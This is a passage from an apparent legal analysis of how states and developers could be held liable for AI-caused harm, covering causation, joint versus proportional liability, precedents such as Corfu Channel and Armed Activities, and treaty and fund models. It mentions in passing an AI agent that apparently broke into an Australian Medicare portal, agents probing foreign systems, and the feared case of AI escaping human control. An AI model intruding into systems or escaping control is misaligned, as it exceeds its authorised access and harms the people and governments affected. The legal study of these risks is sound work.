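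Australia now plans to fill part of the gap itself. Stanciuc reports that Australia's coming AI law will create a regulator with power to impose large fines, and will make developers report serious incidents quickly and let outside experts test their systems. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), also included the question of what AI firms should have to share during an incident. If the law covers foreign companies' internal agents, the next claim will start with better evidence. The law will also remove the American argument that Australia asks of others what it does not require at home.

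### Three changes to the facts

Suppose the agent had run on an open model that an American developer had released for anyone to download, and that a stranger was running it on a rented computer in a third country. Australia could test the model without anyone's permission, which is an advantage over the real case. But a duty to contain internal agents would no longer help, because the developer would not be operating the agent. Australia would have to argue that the United States should have stopped the release, and the United States could again raise the replacement defence, that the stranger could have used another open model of similar ability. Australia would also lose its complaint about late notice, since the developer would probably never have known of the break-in. The claim would most likely fail because Australia could not show that careful regulation would have changed the outcome.

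If the agent were again on OpenAI's servers, but directed by a customer using a false name and a stolen card, Australia could not bring a claim against the customer's home state without knowing who the customer was. The customer's anonymity would not by itself defeat the claim against the United States, which concerns supervision of the company. The main weakness of that claim is delay in finding the intrusion. If OpenAI deleted customers' logs after 30 days and found the intrusion on day 54, Australia could prove the break-in but not its cause, because nobody could establish what the customer had asked for or which safeguard had failed.

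Finally, suppose that agents from five developers in five countries probed the portal in the same week. If only one got in, and nobody can tell which, each state can say that the agent responsible probably came from one of the other four countries. The NESS test cannot help, because a court must know what each agent did before applying it. Under the ordinary burden of proof, all five claims fail, although one of them is certainly valid.

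If all five agents got in, the server's records might prove each intrusion. Each state would then argue that Australia would have needed the same forensic investigation even without the agent from that state's developer. That argument fails under the NESS test, because any one of the intrusions was enough to make the investigation necessary. Australia could establish causation against all five states, and the court would have to divide the modest cost of one investigation among them.

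## How much would one state owe when several contributed?

If agents from five countries broke into the same Australian portal, each of the five states might owe the whole cost of the investigation, a fifth of it, or whatever sum a court thought fair. International law has some authority for each answer. Joint and several liability lets the claimant recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. If liability is proportional, each wrongdoer pays only for its own contribution. A court can also award a global sum, a single round figure fixed on equitable grounds when the evidence does not allow exact calculation.

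### What the choice is worth

Suppose an AI-assisted attack costs the claimant $100 million. Three states failed to supervise their developers, and a court finds that state A contributed 50 per cent of the loss, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. The claimant can sue only C. C owes the full $100 million under joint and several liability but only $20 million under proportional shares, in which case the claimant cannot recover the other $80 million.

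These figures hold only if the claimant would have lost nothing had all three states done their duty. If it would have lost $40 million anyway, the three breaches account for only $60 million of the loss, and C's 20 per cent share falls to $12 million. Under joint and several liability, C would still owe the full $60 million.

| Loss if all three states had done their duty | C owes under joint and several liability | C owes under proportional shares | Loss the claimant bears under proportional shares |
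|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| $40 million | $60 million | $12 million | $88 million |

The two rules differ mainly in who bears the loss when A and B can't be made to pay. If C pays everything, it has a right of recourse against A for $50 million and B for $30 million, but it may be no more able to collect than the claimant was. The rules also require different evidence. The claimant has to prove that C was a cause of the loss for joint and several liability, while proportional shares require someone to prove the 50-30-20 split, and contributions to AI harm often don't divide that neatly.

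### One wrongful act or several?

Article 47 of the Articles on state responsibility applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) gives three examples: two states carry out an operation together, they act through a common body such as a joint authority for a boundary river, or one state directs and controls the other. The claimant can then hold each state responsible for the whole of the conduct. Article 47 also stops the claimant from recovering more than it lost, and does not affect any right the responsible states have to recover from each other.

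States commit separate wrongful acts when, for instance, each lets its own factories pollute the same river. Each state has broken its own obligation through its own conduct, even though the result is a single harm, the death of the fish. Article 47 does not apply here.

Most AI claims would resemble the polluted river, because each state would have committed a separate act. If each of two governments failed to supervise its own developer, there would be two acts, even if criminals combined the two developers' models in one attack. A state that launches an attack and a state that failed to supervise the developer of the model used in it also commit separate acts. Two governments would be responsible for the same act, however, if they ran a single testing institute as a common body and its inspectors cleared a dangerous model.

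Cooperation between the governments does not necessarily change this. In the Channel Tunnel arbitration, the tunnel's operators argued that France and the United Kingdom were jointly and severally liable because they had agreed to coordinate security. Nollkaemper and colleagues report that the tribunal rejected this argument, although it held both states responsible for failing to keep order around the French terminal. Governments would not have to pay for each other's failures merely because they had agreed to coordinate their AI testing.

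### The case for making one state pay for everything

When several states commit the same act, each is fully liable under the ordinary rules, because each committed the act that caused the whole injury. Lawyers disagree about whether each is also fully liable when the states commit separate acts that contribute to the same injury. The best authority for full liability in that case is the Commission's commentary on Article 31, under which a state is responsible for all the consequences of its wrongful conduct that are not too remote, unless some part of the injury is "severable in causal terms".

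The Commission's main example is *Corfu Channel*, in which the United Kingdom recovered the full amount of its claim from Albania even though another state, apparently Yugoslavia, had laid the mines. Albania's absence from the hearing on the amount weakens this precedent, because the judges heard no argument for a reduction.

The *Zafiro* award of 1925 goes further. The Chinese crew of an American supply ship had looted British property in the Philippines, but so had Filipino insurgents, and nobody could tell who had taken what. The tribunal held the United States liable for all of it because the crew had taken a substantial part. Because others had done a considerable part of the damage, the tribunal refused to award interest, which works as a rough discount. A claimant could cite the award if its own records show that criminals used the respondent's model heavily but don't show which files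 they stole with it and which with other models.

The UN Compensation Commission did not require Iraq to pay for losses caused only by the trade embargo. But where the embargo and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had both caused a business loss, the Commission's governing council allowed the claimant to recover all of it from Iraq.

In their 2020 principles, Nollkaemper and his co-authors drew a general rule from this material: each state that shares responsibility for an indivisible injury must make full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. They argue that injured parties might otherwise have no remedy, because they have so little access to international courts. They also argue that a victim should not have to prove how much damage each wrongdoer did when it is certain that together they did all of it. They concede that the International Law Commission has not clearly recognised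 this rule.

They also rely on Judge Simma's separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States had claimed against Iran for dangers to Gulf shipping during the Iran–Iraq war, dangers that both Iran and Iraq had helped create. After what he called a modest study of national laws, Simma concluded that joint and several liability was a general principle of law, and he saw no objection to holding Iran responsible for all the damage. But he was writing only for himself, and the Court rejected the American claim on other grounds.

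The exception for negligible contributions means the claimant would still face the problem of measurement. Under the 2020 principles, a state with a negligible part may owe partial reparation based on its estimated contribution. Suppose a court treats 2 per cent of a $100 million loss as negligible but not 4 per cent. The 2 per cent state would owe $2 million and the 4 per cent state $100 million. Respondents near the threshold would therefore dispute the percentages as fiercely as they would under proportional shares.

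### The case for shares

Paragraph 98 of the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) supports holding one wrongdoer liable for all the harm in some situations, citing *Corfu Channel*, and dividing liability among the wrongdoers in others. The judges gave no test for telling these situations apart.

The most plausible test is whether the injury can be divided, since the Court cited the Commission's passage on severable injury when it mentioned division. Suppose criminals shut down 20 similar hospitals, ten of them with a model from state A, six with one from B and four with one from C. The damage can be divided, and C should pay for four hospitals, or 20 per cent of the damage. If the criminals instead needed all three models to shut down a single hospital, no part of the damage can be attributed to C alone. Setting C's share at 20 per cent would then require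 a judgment about the relative importance of its contribution, and the case for making C pay for everything is much stronger.

The European Court of Human Rights has divided compensation between states. After Belgium sent an asylum seeker back to Greece, where he was detained in inhuman conditions, the court ordered both states to pay him, Belgium considerably more than Greece. Both were parties to the case, so together they could compensate him in full. Dividing compensation is harder to justify when the other wrongdoers are not parties and nobody will pay their share.

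Three Dutch courts assigned the state different shares of liability on the same facts. During the Srebrenica massacre, Dutch peacekeepers did not let about 350 men stay in a United Nations compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. A district court held the Netherlands fully responsible for the deaths. The court of appeal reduced the state's liability to 30 per cent, the court's estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if the peacekeepers had acted properly. In 2019 the Supreme Court put that chance at 10 per cent and reduced the liability to match.

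The Dutch percentages measure the chance that proper conduct would have saved the men, not how Dutch fault compared with that of the killers. This approach would suit a claim against a negligent AI regulator, because a court can estimate how far supervision would have reduced the risk without deciding how blameworthy the attackers were. The courts applied Dutch law, though, and Nollkaemper and his co-authors find no equivalent doctrine in international law.

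### The global sum in *Armed Activities*

The judges in *Armed Activities* could have chosen between full liability and shares. Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani, and the Congo claimed for 1,937 injured civilians. The judges found that number plausible but said they could not apportion a specific share of the injuries to Uganda. They did not say that Uganda should pay for all of them, but included them in a global sum for all damage to persons, without explaining how much Rwanda's part had reduced that sum.

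The court must set a global sum within the range of possibilities that the evidence indicates, and it also takes equitable considerations into account. The Congo received $325 million in all.

| Type of damage | Award |
|---|---|
| Persons | $225 million |
| Property | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $60 million |
| The wider economy | Nothing |
| Total | $325 million |

Accounts differ on how much the Congo had asked for. Foster puts the claim at about $13 billion, which makes the award about 2.5 per cent of it. The Phnom Penh Post's *UN court orders Uganda pay DRC 325m war compensation* gives $11 billion, which makes it about 3 per cent. Uganda had to pay in five annual instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026. The Court was satisfied that Uganda could afford this, so it did not decide whether a poor state should pay less than the damage it caused.

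Much of the shortfall came from weak evidence. The Congo had identified 342 rapes in Ituri, the occupied district, and multiplied the number by five because victims often do not report them. The judges agreed that such crimes go unreported but rejected the multiplier as unsubstantiated. They awarded nothing for the 2,000 soldiers the Congo said had been killed, because they expected a state to have at least minimal records of its own dead. They also noted that other bodies that had relaxed the standard of proof for large groups of victims had reduced the awards to allow for the extra uncertainty.

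The rejected claim for damage to the wider economy is the part most relevant to AI. The Congo relied on an econometric study, and the judges held that a model designed to show general trends was not reliable enough for an award of reparation. A state's claim for losses from AI-assisted fraud could be rejected for the same reason if the state estimates those losses with a model of its whole economy instead of adding up documented losses.

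A global sum lets a court compensate the claimant without choosing between full liability and shares. In the example of A, B and C, if the evidence put C's contribution between 10 and 30 per cent, the judges could award $20 million or $25 million and say the sum was fair. Neither party could predict the figure or check it afterwards.

Khubchandani and Rudall's *Counting the Cost of Climate Change* criticises the global-sum method for involving too little reasoning and tending to undercompensate. It says that claimants in both of the Court's environmental compensation cases received less than 5 per cent of what they sought. It favours an open discount, which would reduce the award when the evidence of causation is only partly sufficient. The Court's experts suggested such discounts in *Armed Activities*, but the judges neither adopted nor rejected them. The International Law Commission is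 taking up compensation as a topic and may produce clearer rules. Until then, a global sum is the most likely award in an AI claim that involves several states and incomplete records, especially since the Court endorsed the method again in its climate opinion.

### A proposal for climate change

In 2025 the lawyer María de Arcos Tejerizo proposed on a Columbia Law School blog applying joint and several liability to climate damage. A state that lost a harbour could then recover the whole cost from any one responsible state, without proving how much of the damage each state had caused. She also expects the rule to deter, because a government that now dismisses its emissions as negligible would have to consider that it might have to pay for all the damage.

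She recognises that this may be unfair. A state responsible for 1 per cent of the wrongful emissions could owe 100 times its share, which fits badly with the principle in climate law that states have different responsibilities depending on their circumstances. Judge Nolte's view that a court must divide compensation for collective harm avoids this result. Many emissions are also lawful, so a state might have to pay for damage that no wrongful act caused. De Arcos Tejerizo suggests the rule would probably have to rest on the risk an activity creates instead of on fault. That would go beyond interpreting the law of state responsibility, which requires a wrongful act, so states would have to agree to it.

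The objection that one state pays far more than its share is weaker for most AI harms, because few states have frontier developers. State C in the example would pay five times its share, not 100 times. The objection is stronger when one wrongdoer is much more at fault than another. If a foreign intelligence service breaks into a ministry using a model that another government carelessly left untested, full liability would make the careless government pay for what the spies chose to do. *Corfu Channel* supports that result, but Albania knew about the mines and gave no warning, which is worse than failing to order a test.

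Making one state pay for everyone would be much less open to the complaint of unfairness if that state had a reliable right of recourse, meaning a right to recover the other states' shares. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects provides such a right. Jointly liable states divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish the extent of each state's fault. De Arcos Tejerizo finds no adequate general procedure of this kind, so a state that paid for everyone might have to rely on diplomacy to get any of the money back.

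### When the other wrongdoer is not in court

The *Monetary Gold* case arose from the unpaid *Corfu Channel* judgment. In 1943 German forces removed Albanian gold from Rome. After the war the United Kingdom wanted the gold as part payment of what Albania owed for the damaged destroyers, while Italy claimed it as compensation for Albania's seizure of an Italian-controlled bank. Deciding Italy's claim would have required the Court to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy. Albania had not consented to the case, so in 1954 the Court declined to decide the claim.

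Australia tried to use this principle against Nauru, a Pacific island it had administered with New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mining had stripped much of the island of its phosphate, and Nauru sued Australia alone. Australia objected that a judgment against it would also be a judgment on its two partners. In 1992 the Court let the case proceed because it did not have to decide the partners' responsibility before deciding Australia's, although a finding against Australia might well have implications for them.

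The judges expressly left open whether Australia would owe all of the damage or only part, and the case settled before they had to decide. Australia agreed to pay an amount corresponding to Nauru's full claim, without formally accepting responsibility, and the other two governments later contributed. The result resembled joint and several liability with a right of recourse, but it was an agreement among three friendly governments and does not show that the law required it.

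In 1995 the Court declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor. The judges could not assess Australia's conduct without first deciding whether Indonesia was lawfully in East Timor, and Indonesia was not a party to the case.

Suppose the government of the ministry that foreign spies broke into with a commercial AI model sues the developer's state for failing to supervise the developer. The Court would have to decide what that state should have done and whether doing it would have stopped the break-in. It would not have to decide who the spies were, just as it held Albania responsible in 1949 without deciding who had laid the mines. The claim should therefore survive, as Nauru's did.

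The claimant's pleadings can still undermine its case. If it alleges that the developer's state knowingly assisted the attacker's state, the Court must first find that the attacker's state acted unlawfully, and *Monetary Gold* will probably block the claim. The claimant should therefore describe the attacker as an intruder, though the respondent has a strong incentive to name the foreign government. If the claimant sues the attacker's state instead, the *Monetary Gold* objection barely arises, because the Court can judge the intrusion without ruling on how another government supervised the developer.

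Proportional shares make the problem worse, because the judges would have to assess the absent state's fault to decide that the developer's state was 30 per cent at fault and the attacker's state 70 per cent. The Court may therefore be unable to grant a respondent's request to divide liability by fault. It could avoid assessing the absent state by measuring only how much the respondent's failure raised the risk, as the Dutch courts did, or by making the respondent pay for all the harm.

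Lawyers disagree on how much of the *Monetary Gold* objection remains after the climate opinion. An analysis in *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, 2025) treats paragraph 431 as dismissing it. Foster's view that the objection could still succeed is safer, because the paragraph does not settle what a court should do when one state's responsibility depends on another's.

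### Why the main AI powers are hard to sue

A claim can proceed only if the Court has jurisdiction over at least one of the responsible states. Khubchandani and Rudall set out three ways for a state to consent to jurisdiction: a standing declaration, a treaty that refers disputes to the Court, or acceptance in a particular case. The United States withdrew its declaration after the Court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's claim over American support for rebels there, and China has none in force. No treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over AI harm specifically, so a claimant would have to bring its claim under a treaty on another subject. Neither government is likely to accept jurisdiction in a case that it might lose.

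In the example, A and B could easily be the United States and China, with C a smaller contributor that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, as the United Kingdom has with reservations. Joint and several liability would then make the state most willing to go to court pay the full amount. A first award of $100 million for a 20 per cent contribution would give that state a strong reason to narrow or withdraw its acceptance of jurisdiction before the next claim, as it is able to do.

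## Could a treaty spare claimants the proof of causation?

When states agree on special rules, those rules override the general law of responsibility. For some dangerous activities, states have agreed that somebody will pay even if nobody broke the law. In the hospital example, the claimant has to prove both that the respondent's failure to supervise let a dangerous model out and that the model then caused the loss. A treaty can remove the first requirement. The treaties below all keep some form of the second, though several make it easier to prove.

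### A satellite over Canada

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971) makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The claimant need not show carelessness or a breach of the law. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so the rule also covers launches by private companies. The launching state cannot avoid liability by arguing that stricter licensing would not have prevented the damage.

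Liability does depend on fault when one country's satellite damages another's in space. But if two satellites collide and the debris injures people on the ground in a third country, both launching states are jointly and severally liable to that country, whoever caused the collision. A launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving gross negligence or intent to cause damage on the claimant's side. Under a similar rule for AI, a hospital's delay in installing a security update would probably not reduce the compensation.

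On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. According to the Canadian statement of claim, included in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. Canada had little trouble proving where the fragments came from, because one had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs.

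Canada still argued causation with some care. It said that it would not have searched for and removed the debris but for the crash, and that it was claiming only costs "proximately caused" by the crash. The operation had cost nearly C$14 million, but Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. Much the same deduction would reduce Australia's Medicare claim.

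In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million, about half the claim and just over a fifth of the cleanup cost, without expressly accepting liability. If the talks had failed, either state could have demanded a claims commission, but its award would have been binding only if both had agreed to be bound.

NASA's chief lawyer explained the remaining causal test in 1979, when the American space station Skylab was about to fall. He said a claimant would only have to establish that Skylab had in fact caused the damage. Causation is usually easy to prove for satellites, because experts can identify the wreckage and few other things damage the ground in the same way.

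Suppose a treaty made each state absolutely liable for damage done abroad by AI agents that companies run from its territory. Australia could then rely largely on OpenAI's admission about the Medicare breach, and would not have to prove what the American government should have required. Australia might still fail to prove damage. The space convention covers death, injury and harm to health or property, and Canada had to argue that radioactive debris on its land was damage to property. An agent that reads files and leaves a few behind may not have damaged any property, so an AI treaty would have to list intrusion and the cost of responding to it as damage.

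### One company answers for the reactor

Nuclear treaties make a company liable instead of a state. Under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), the operator of an installation is liable "upon proof that such damage was caused by a nuclear incident" at the installation or involving nuclear substances from it. A public authority designates or recognises the operator, so victims know whom to sue. Liability that might have fallen on a designer or supplier goes to the operator, which lawyers call channelling.

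Channelling also resolves most disputes over intervening acts. Tran notes that the operator remains liable even after a terrorist attack, because it is considered best placed to protect the plant, although the treaties generally excuse damage from armed conflict or civil war. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a developer could not escape liability by blaming the criminal who used its model.

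The Paris Convention also has a rule for mixed causes. If a nuclear incident and another accident cause damage together, and their effects can't reasonably be separated, all of it counts as nuclear damage. A similar rule for AI would help a hospital that lost its systems to a gang working partly by hand and partly with an AI model. It would not make all of a country's fraud losses count as AI damage, because AI may have played no part in many of the frauds.

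Victims of a nuclear accident must still connect their injuries to radiation. Someone who develops cancer twenty years later may be unable to prove that the reactor caused it. Tran reports that the 2004 amendments extended the time limit for personal injury claims to thirty years. This helps people whose illness appears late, but it does not give them better evidence.

Nuclear operators usually get a cap on what they owe in return for strict liability, and they have to carry insurance up to that cap. Tran describes three layers under the Paris Convention and its supplementary treaty: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. At those minimum amounts, victims of an accident that cost €6 billion would recover a quarter of their losses. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention*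 (2020) explains that insurers usually have to pool their money across borders to cover an accident of this size, and need uniform liability rules to do so.

### When nobody was careless

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) extend this approach to hazardous activities in general. They assume that the state where the activity took place used due diligence and that harm crossed the border anyway. A claim under the duty to prevent fails in such a case, which could arise with AI if competent testers missed a danger in a model.

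Under the principles, each state should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for foreign victims. It should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to hold insurance or other financial security, and set up industry funds where appropriate. If these measures do not provide enough, the state should ensure that more money is available, though it need not pay the compensation itself. The principles do not bind states, and they do not affect claims for breach of the duty to prevent harm.

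The commentary concedes that strict liability does not remove the difficulty of connecting the damage to the activity, and calls causation "a highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law". It says claims over harm that builds up gradually are uncommon for this reason.

The principles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which excludes the effects of trade or monetary policy. An AI agent that opens the gates of a dam clearly has physical consequences. A chatbot that defrauds pensioners probably does not, and locking a hospital's records falls somewhere in between. In *Duties Owed*, Walton proposes a broader basis for liability, under which a state must redress serious transboundary harm even if it committed no wrongful act, and the causal link need not be physical. But Walton is writing about state-sponsored cyberattacks, and applying the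 proposal to the products of private developers would extend it considerably. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, states have accepted liability of their own essentially only for space activities.

A drafter who copied existing treaties would also have to watch their exceptions. According to the commentary, these typically excuse an operator that took all appropriate measures if the damage resulted wholly from a third party's intentional wrongdoing. A developer would cite that exception after almost every cyberattack. The nuclear rule, under which the operator pays even after sabotage, suits AI misuse better.

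### Presuming the link

A law can also keep causation as a requirement but make the other side disprove it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. But once the defect is established, the court presumes the link if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that the link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

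Suppose a hospital's AI tool is known to misread decimal points, and a patient receives ten times the correct dose. Under the directive, the court would presume that the defect caused the overdose, and the manufacturer would have to show, for example, that a nurse had typed the wrong number. The directive would not help a claimant state directly, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain losses. The presumption also covers only the link between the defect and the damage, whereas a claimant state struggles mainly to prove the link between a government's omission and the defect.

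A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have been a better model. A court could have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care influenced what the AI system did, if the duty was meant to prevent the harm and such influence was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused the damage. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

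A treaty could apply the same idea to governments. The claimant's 60 per cent case in the hospital example depended on three steps: testing would have revealed the danger, somebody would have restricted the model, and the attack would then have failed. If a court had to presume the first two steps once the claimant proved a breach, the claimant would have to prove only the third and would have an 83 per cent case. The respondent could rebut the presumption by testing the stored model and showing that a competent regulator would have found nothing. It is fairer to ask this of the respondent than of the claimant, since the respondent's developers hold the model and the records.

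The ICJ refused to presume causation in its 2025 climate opinion, but it was applying general international law. If both parties had accepted a presumption by treaty, the court would have to apply it.

Presumptions can also take the form of a list, such as the table of injuries and time limits that the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries uses. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. The claimant needs little more than medical records. Scientists can draw up such a table only if they already know which injuries a vaccine causes and how soon, and nobody has comparable knowledge about most AI harms.

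### Funds that pay without blame

Compensation funds can pay for losses without identifying a wrongdoer. In 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage from climate change, on terms that exclude liability and compensation. A vulnerable developing country can ask for help after a cyclone without naming a respondent or proving that anyone broke the law. It needs to show only a loss of the kind associated with climate change, which is far easier than proving one state's share of the damage.

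In exchange, the country gets no right to any particular sum. Contributions are voluntary, and pledges came to roughly $800 million by the end of 2025. Callahan and Mankin estimate that Chevron's emissions alone caused losses of about 2,500 times that amount.

Other funds have steadier income. When an oil spill costs more than the shipowner's insurance covers, an international fund pays the next portion from levies on companies that receive oil by sea. An AI fund could likewise collect a levy on developers' revenue or computing power. The levy only has to divide the cost in a way that contributors will accept, so it could be based on computing power even though that is a poor measure of how much harm a state's developers cause.

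Tran discusses the no-fault schemes that international agencies set up for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, which covered people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could reach victims in similar places. Tran doubts that taxpayers should finance it, because private companies drive AI development for profit and would keep the gains while the public paid for the losses. A levy on developers would answer most of that objection.

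### Strict liability for developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear model to AI. Developers of frontier models would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless or work out which company in the chain was to blame. The developer could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it.

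Trout argues that a cap weakens deterrence less than it seems to, because a company can never pay more than it has. A cap well above a company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, makes more money available than unlimited liability would. Trout also suspects that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care.

Compulsory insurance is also meant to keep the developer that most underestimates the danger from investing the most and winning the market. An insurer makes that developer pay for the danger every year, before anything goes wrong. Trout expects insurers also to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. They would have few past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so they would need to understand how an accident could happen. Trout's prediction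 seems plausible if insurers get good access to the models. Without that access, they may charge every developer a high price, which gives none of them a reason to be safer than its rivals.

Trout's proposal would work through national law and would address the developer's liability, not its government's. A foreign victim would benefit only if that law covered harm abroad. A treaty could help by requiring each member state to impose the same liability on its own developers and let foreign victims claim on equal terms.

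Tran compares several models without recommending one, and is less confident that AI liability can copy the nuclear industry's approach. A reactor has one operator with a large balance sheet, whereas an AI product may combine an American model, a local start-up and a rented server. The start-up may be unable to pay damages, but if the original developer is liable, it pays for changes it never saw. Tran calls the choice close to "practically infeasible". The choice is hardest for open models, because a stranger may have removed the safeguards. Trout's choice to hold the developer liable works fairly well for models that developers run on their own servers, because the developer controls the safeguards and has the logs.

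### What would set off a payment?

Each of these models replaces a hard causal question with an easier one.

| Model | What the claimant no longer has to prove | What still triggers payment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space convention, damage on the ground | Fault, or any breach by the state | A space object caused the damage | The launching state or states |
| Paris Convention | Fault, or which company was to blame | A nuclear incident caused the damage | The operator, then public funds |
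| 2006 principles | Fault | A hazardous activity caused damage through its physical consequences | Mainly the operator and its insurer |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The causal link, in some cases and unless the manufacturer rebuts it | A defect and damage that typically go together | The manufacturer, or the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Climate loss-and-damage fund | Any state's breach or contribution | A loss of a kind associated with climate change | Voluntary contributors |
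| Trout's proposal | Fault, or which company was to blame | A critical AI occurrence caused the loss | The developer and its insurer |

"Damage caused by an AI system" would be a workable trigger when an agent breaks into a portal by itself. It is less clear when a criminal uses a model to write part of an attack, because the developer will argue that the criminal caused the damage and the model was only a tool. A treaty should therefore provide that using the model for a material part of the attack is enough. It should also provide that the availability of other models is no defence, or defendants will raise the replacement argument again when disputing the word "caused".

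Trout suggests defining critical occurrences by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). These criteria could cover an attack on a hospital network, but they would leave out a hundred thousand small frauds, each far below any sensible threshold and many with no record of which model the criminals used.

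For losses like these, a fund could pay according to a statistic, so no one would have to identify a model or a responsible state. Some Caribbean governments already buy hurricane insurance that pays based on measured wind and estimated losses, without waiting for a tally of repair bills. Suppose a country's fraud losses averaged $400 million a year before capable AI models became common, and a treaty required the fund to pay half of any annual losses above $440 million. If losses reached $500 million in a year, the fund would pay $30 million.

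But the fund would pay the same amount if losses had risen because more people were banking online. It would pay nothing if AI had added $100 million in losses while better policing had prevented the same amount. Negotiators would have to make a causal judgment for every future claim when they chose the baseline and the threshold. They could accept some errors in return for speed if the payments were modest, but states would be unlikely to accept the same errors if the fund were paying out billions.

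### Speed, deterrence and the states that would pay

A fund can pay within months, but if it is financed by a flat levy, careful developers pay as much as reckless ones. After paying the victim, the fund could restore some deterrence by recovering money from a developer that had broken safety rules. Low caps on liability are a greater danger, and the International Law Commission warns in its commentary that they could become a "licence to pollute". Germany and Austria objected to channelling when governments drafted the Paris Convention, partly because, as Tran reports, it lets negligent suppliers escape liability.

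Governments also need an incentive to supervise developers. If a developer's insurer pays for everything, the government loses nothing by supervising poorly. The space convention creates this incentive by making the state itself pay, so many governments that license private launches require the companies to carry insurance or repay the state. An AI treaty could do the same by making the developer's state cover losses above the insured amount, though some catastrophes would exceed what any state or insurer could pay.

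The states with the largest AI industries have the most to lose from such a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted absolute liability for satellite damage when they launched most satellites, but each could also expect debris from the other, and the likely bills were small. Almost all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and a single widely used model could cause losses in a hundred countries. Tran expects rivalry between the two powers to make any agreement hard to negotiate. Nuclear liability offers little encouragement, since neither country has joined the Paris Convention or its United Nations counterpart, the Vienna Convention.

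The United States and China might accept a narrower treaty. Their own hospitals could also be victims, and developers may prefer a capped, insurable liability to unpredictable lawsuits in many countries. A first treaty could cover only agents that break into foreign systems while under their developer's control. In those cases, the cause can be proved from the logs, and losses so far have been fairly small.

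Other states could also act without them by requiring insurance from any company that sells AI services in their markets. The EU's directive already lets an injured person claim against the importer when the manufacturer is outside the Union. But such rules cover only products on the local market, so they would not have covered the in-house agent that entered the Medicare portal.

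## If a catastrophe would leave no claimant, does causation still matter?

Lawsuits, insurance and compensation funds all pay somebody after a loss. Some AI researchers fear a loss that would leave nobody to compensate, for instance if AI systems escaped human control and killed everyone, or helped someone make a pathogen that did. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that scientists have no consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

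### Why liability cannot deter extinction

Reparation needs a surviving claimant, a court to hear the claim and a respondent able to pay. Human extinction would remove all three. Governments and companies can foresee this, so the prospect of paying reparation gives them no reason to avoid causing extinction. The causal tests for reparation would not deter them either, because nobody would be left to apply them.

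Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, but he says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, is more hopeful about liability. In July 2026 it published a model bill that would make frontier developers liable without proof of fault, which it says would give them a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Victims could sue for up to six years after discovering their injury, so the incentive is real only where someone survives to discover it.

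An example in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* shows how quickly the incentive weakens. A developer worth $5 billion is working on a model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes. The first costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1 per cent, the second costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and the third costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 per cent. The table shows the price of each programme plus the expected loss, in millions of dollars. The last column assumes a catastrophe that would also destroy the courts.

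| Safety programme | Remaining risk | Cost to society | Cost to the developer under strict liability | Cost to the developer if no court survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Basic | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 10 |
| Advanced | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

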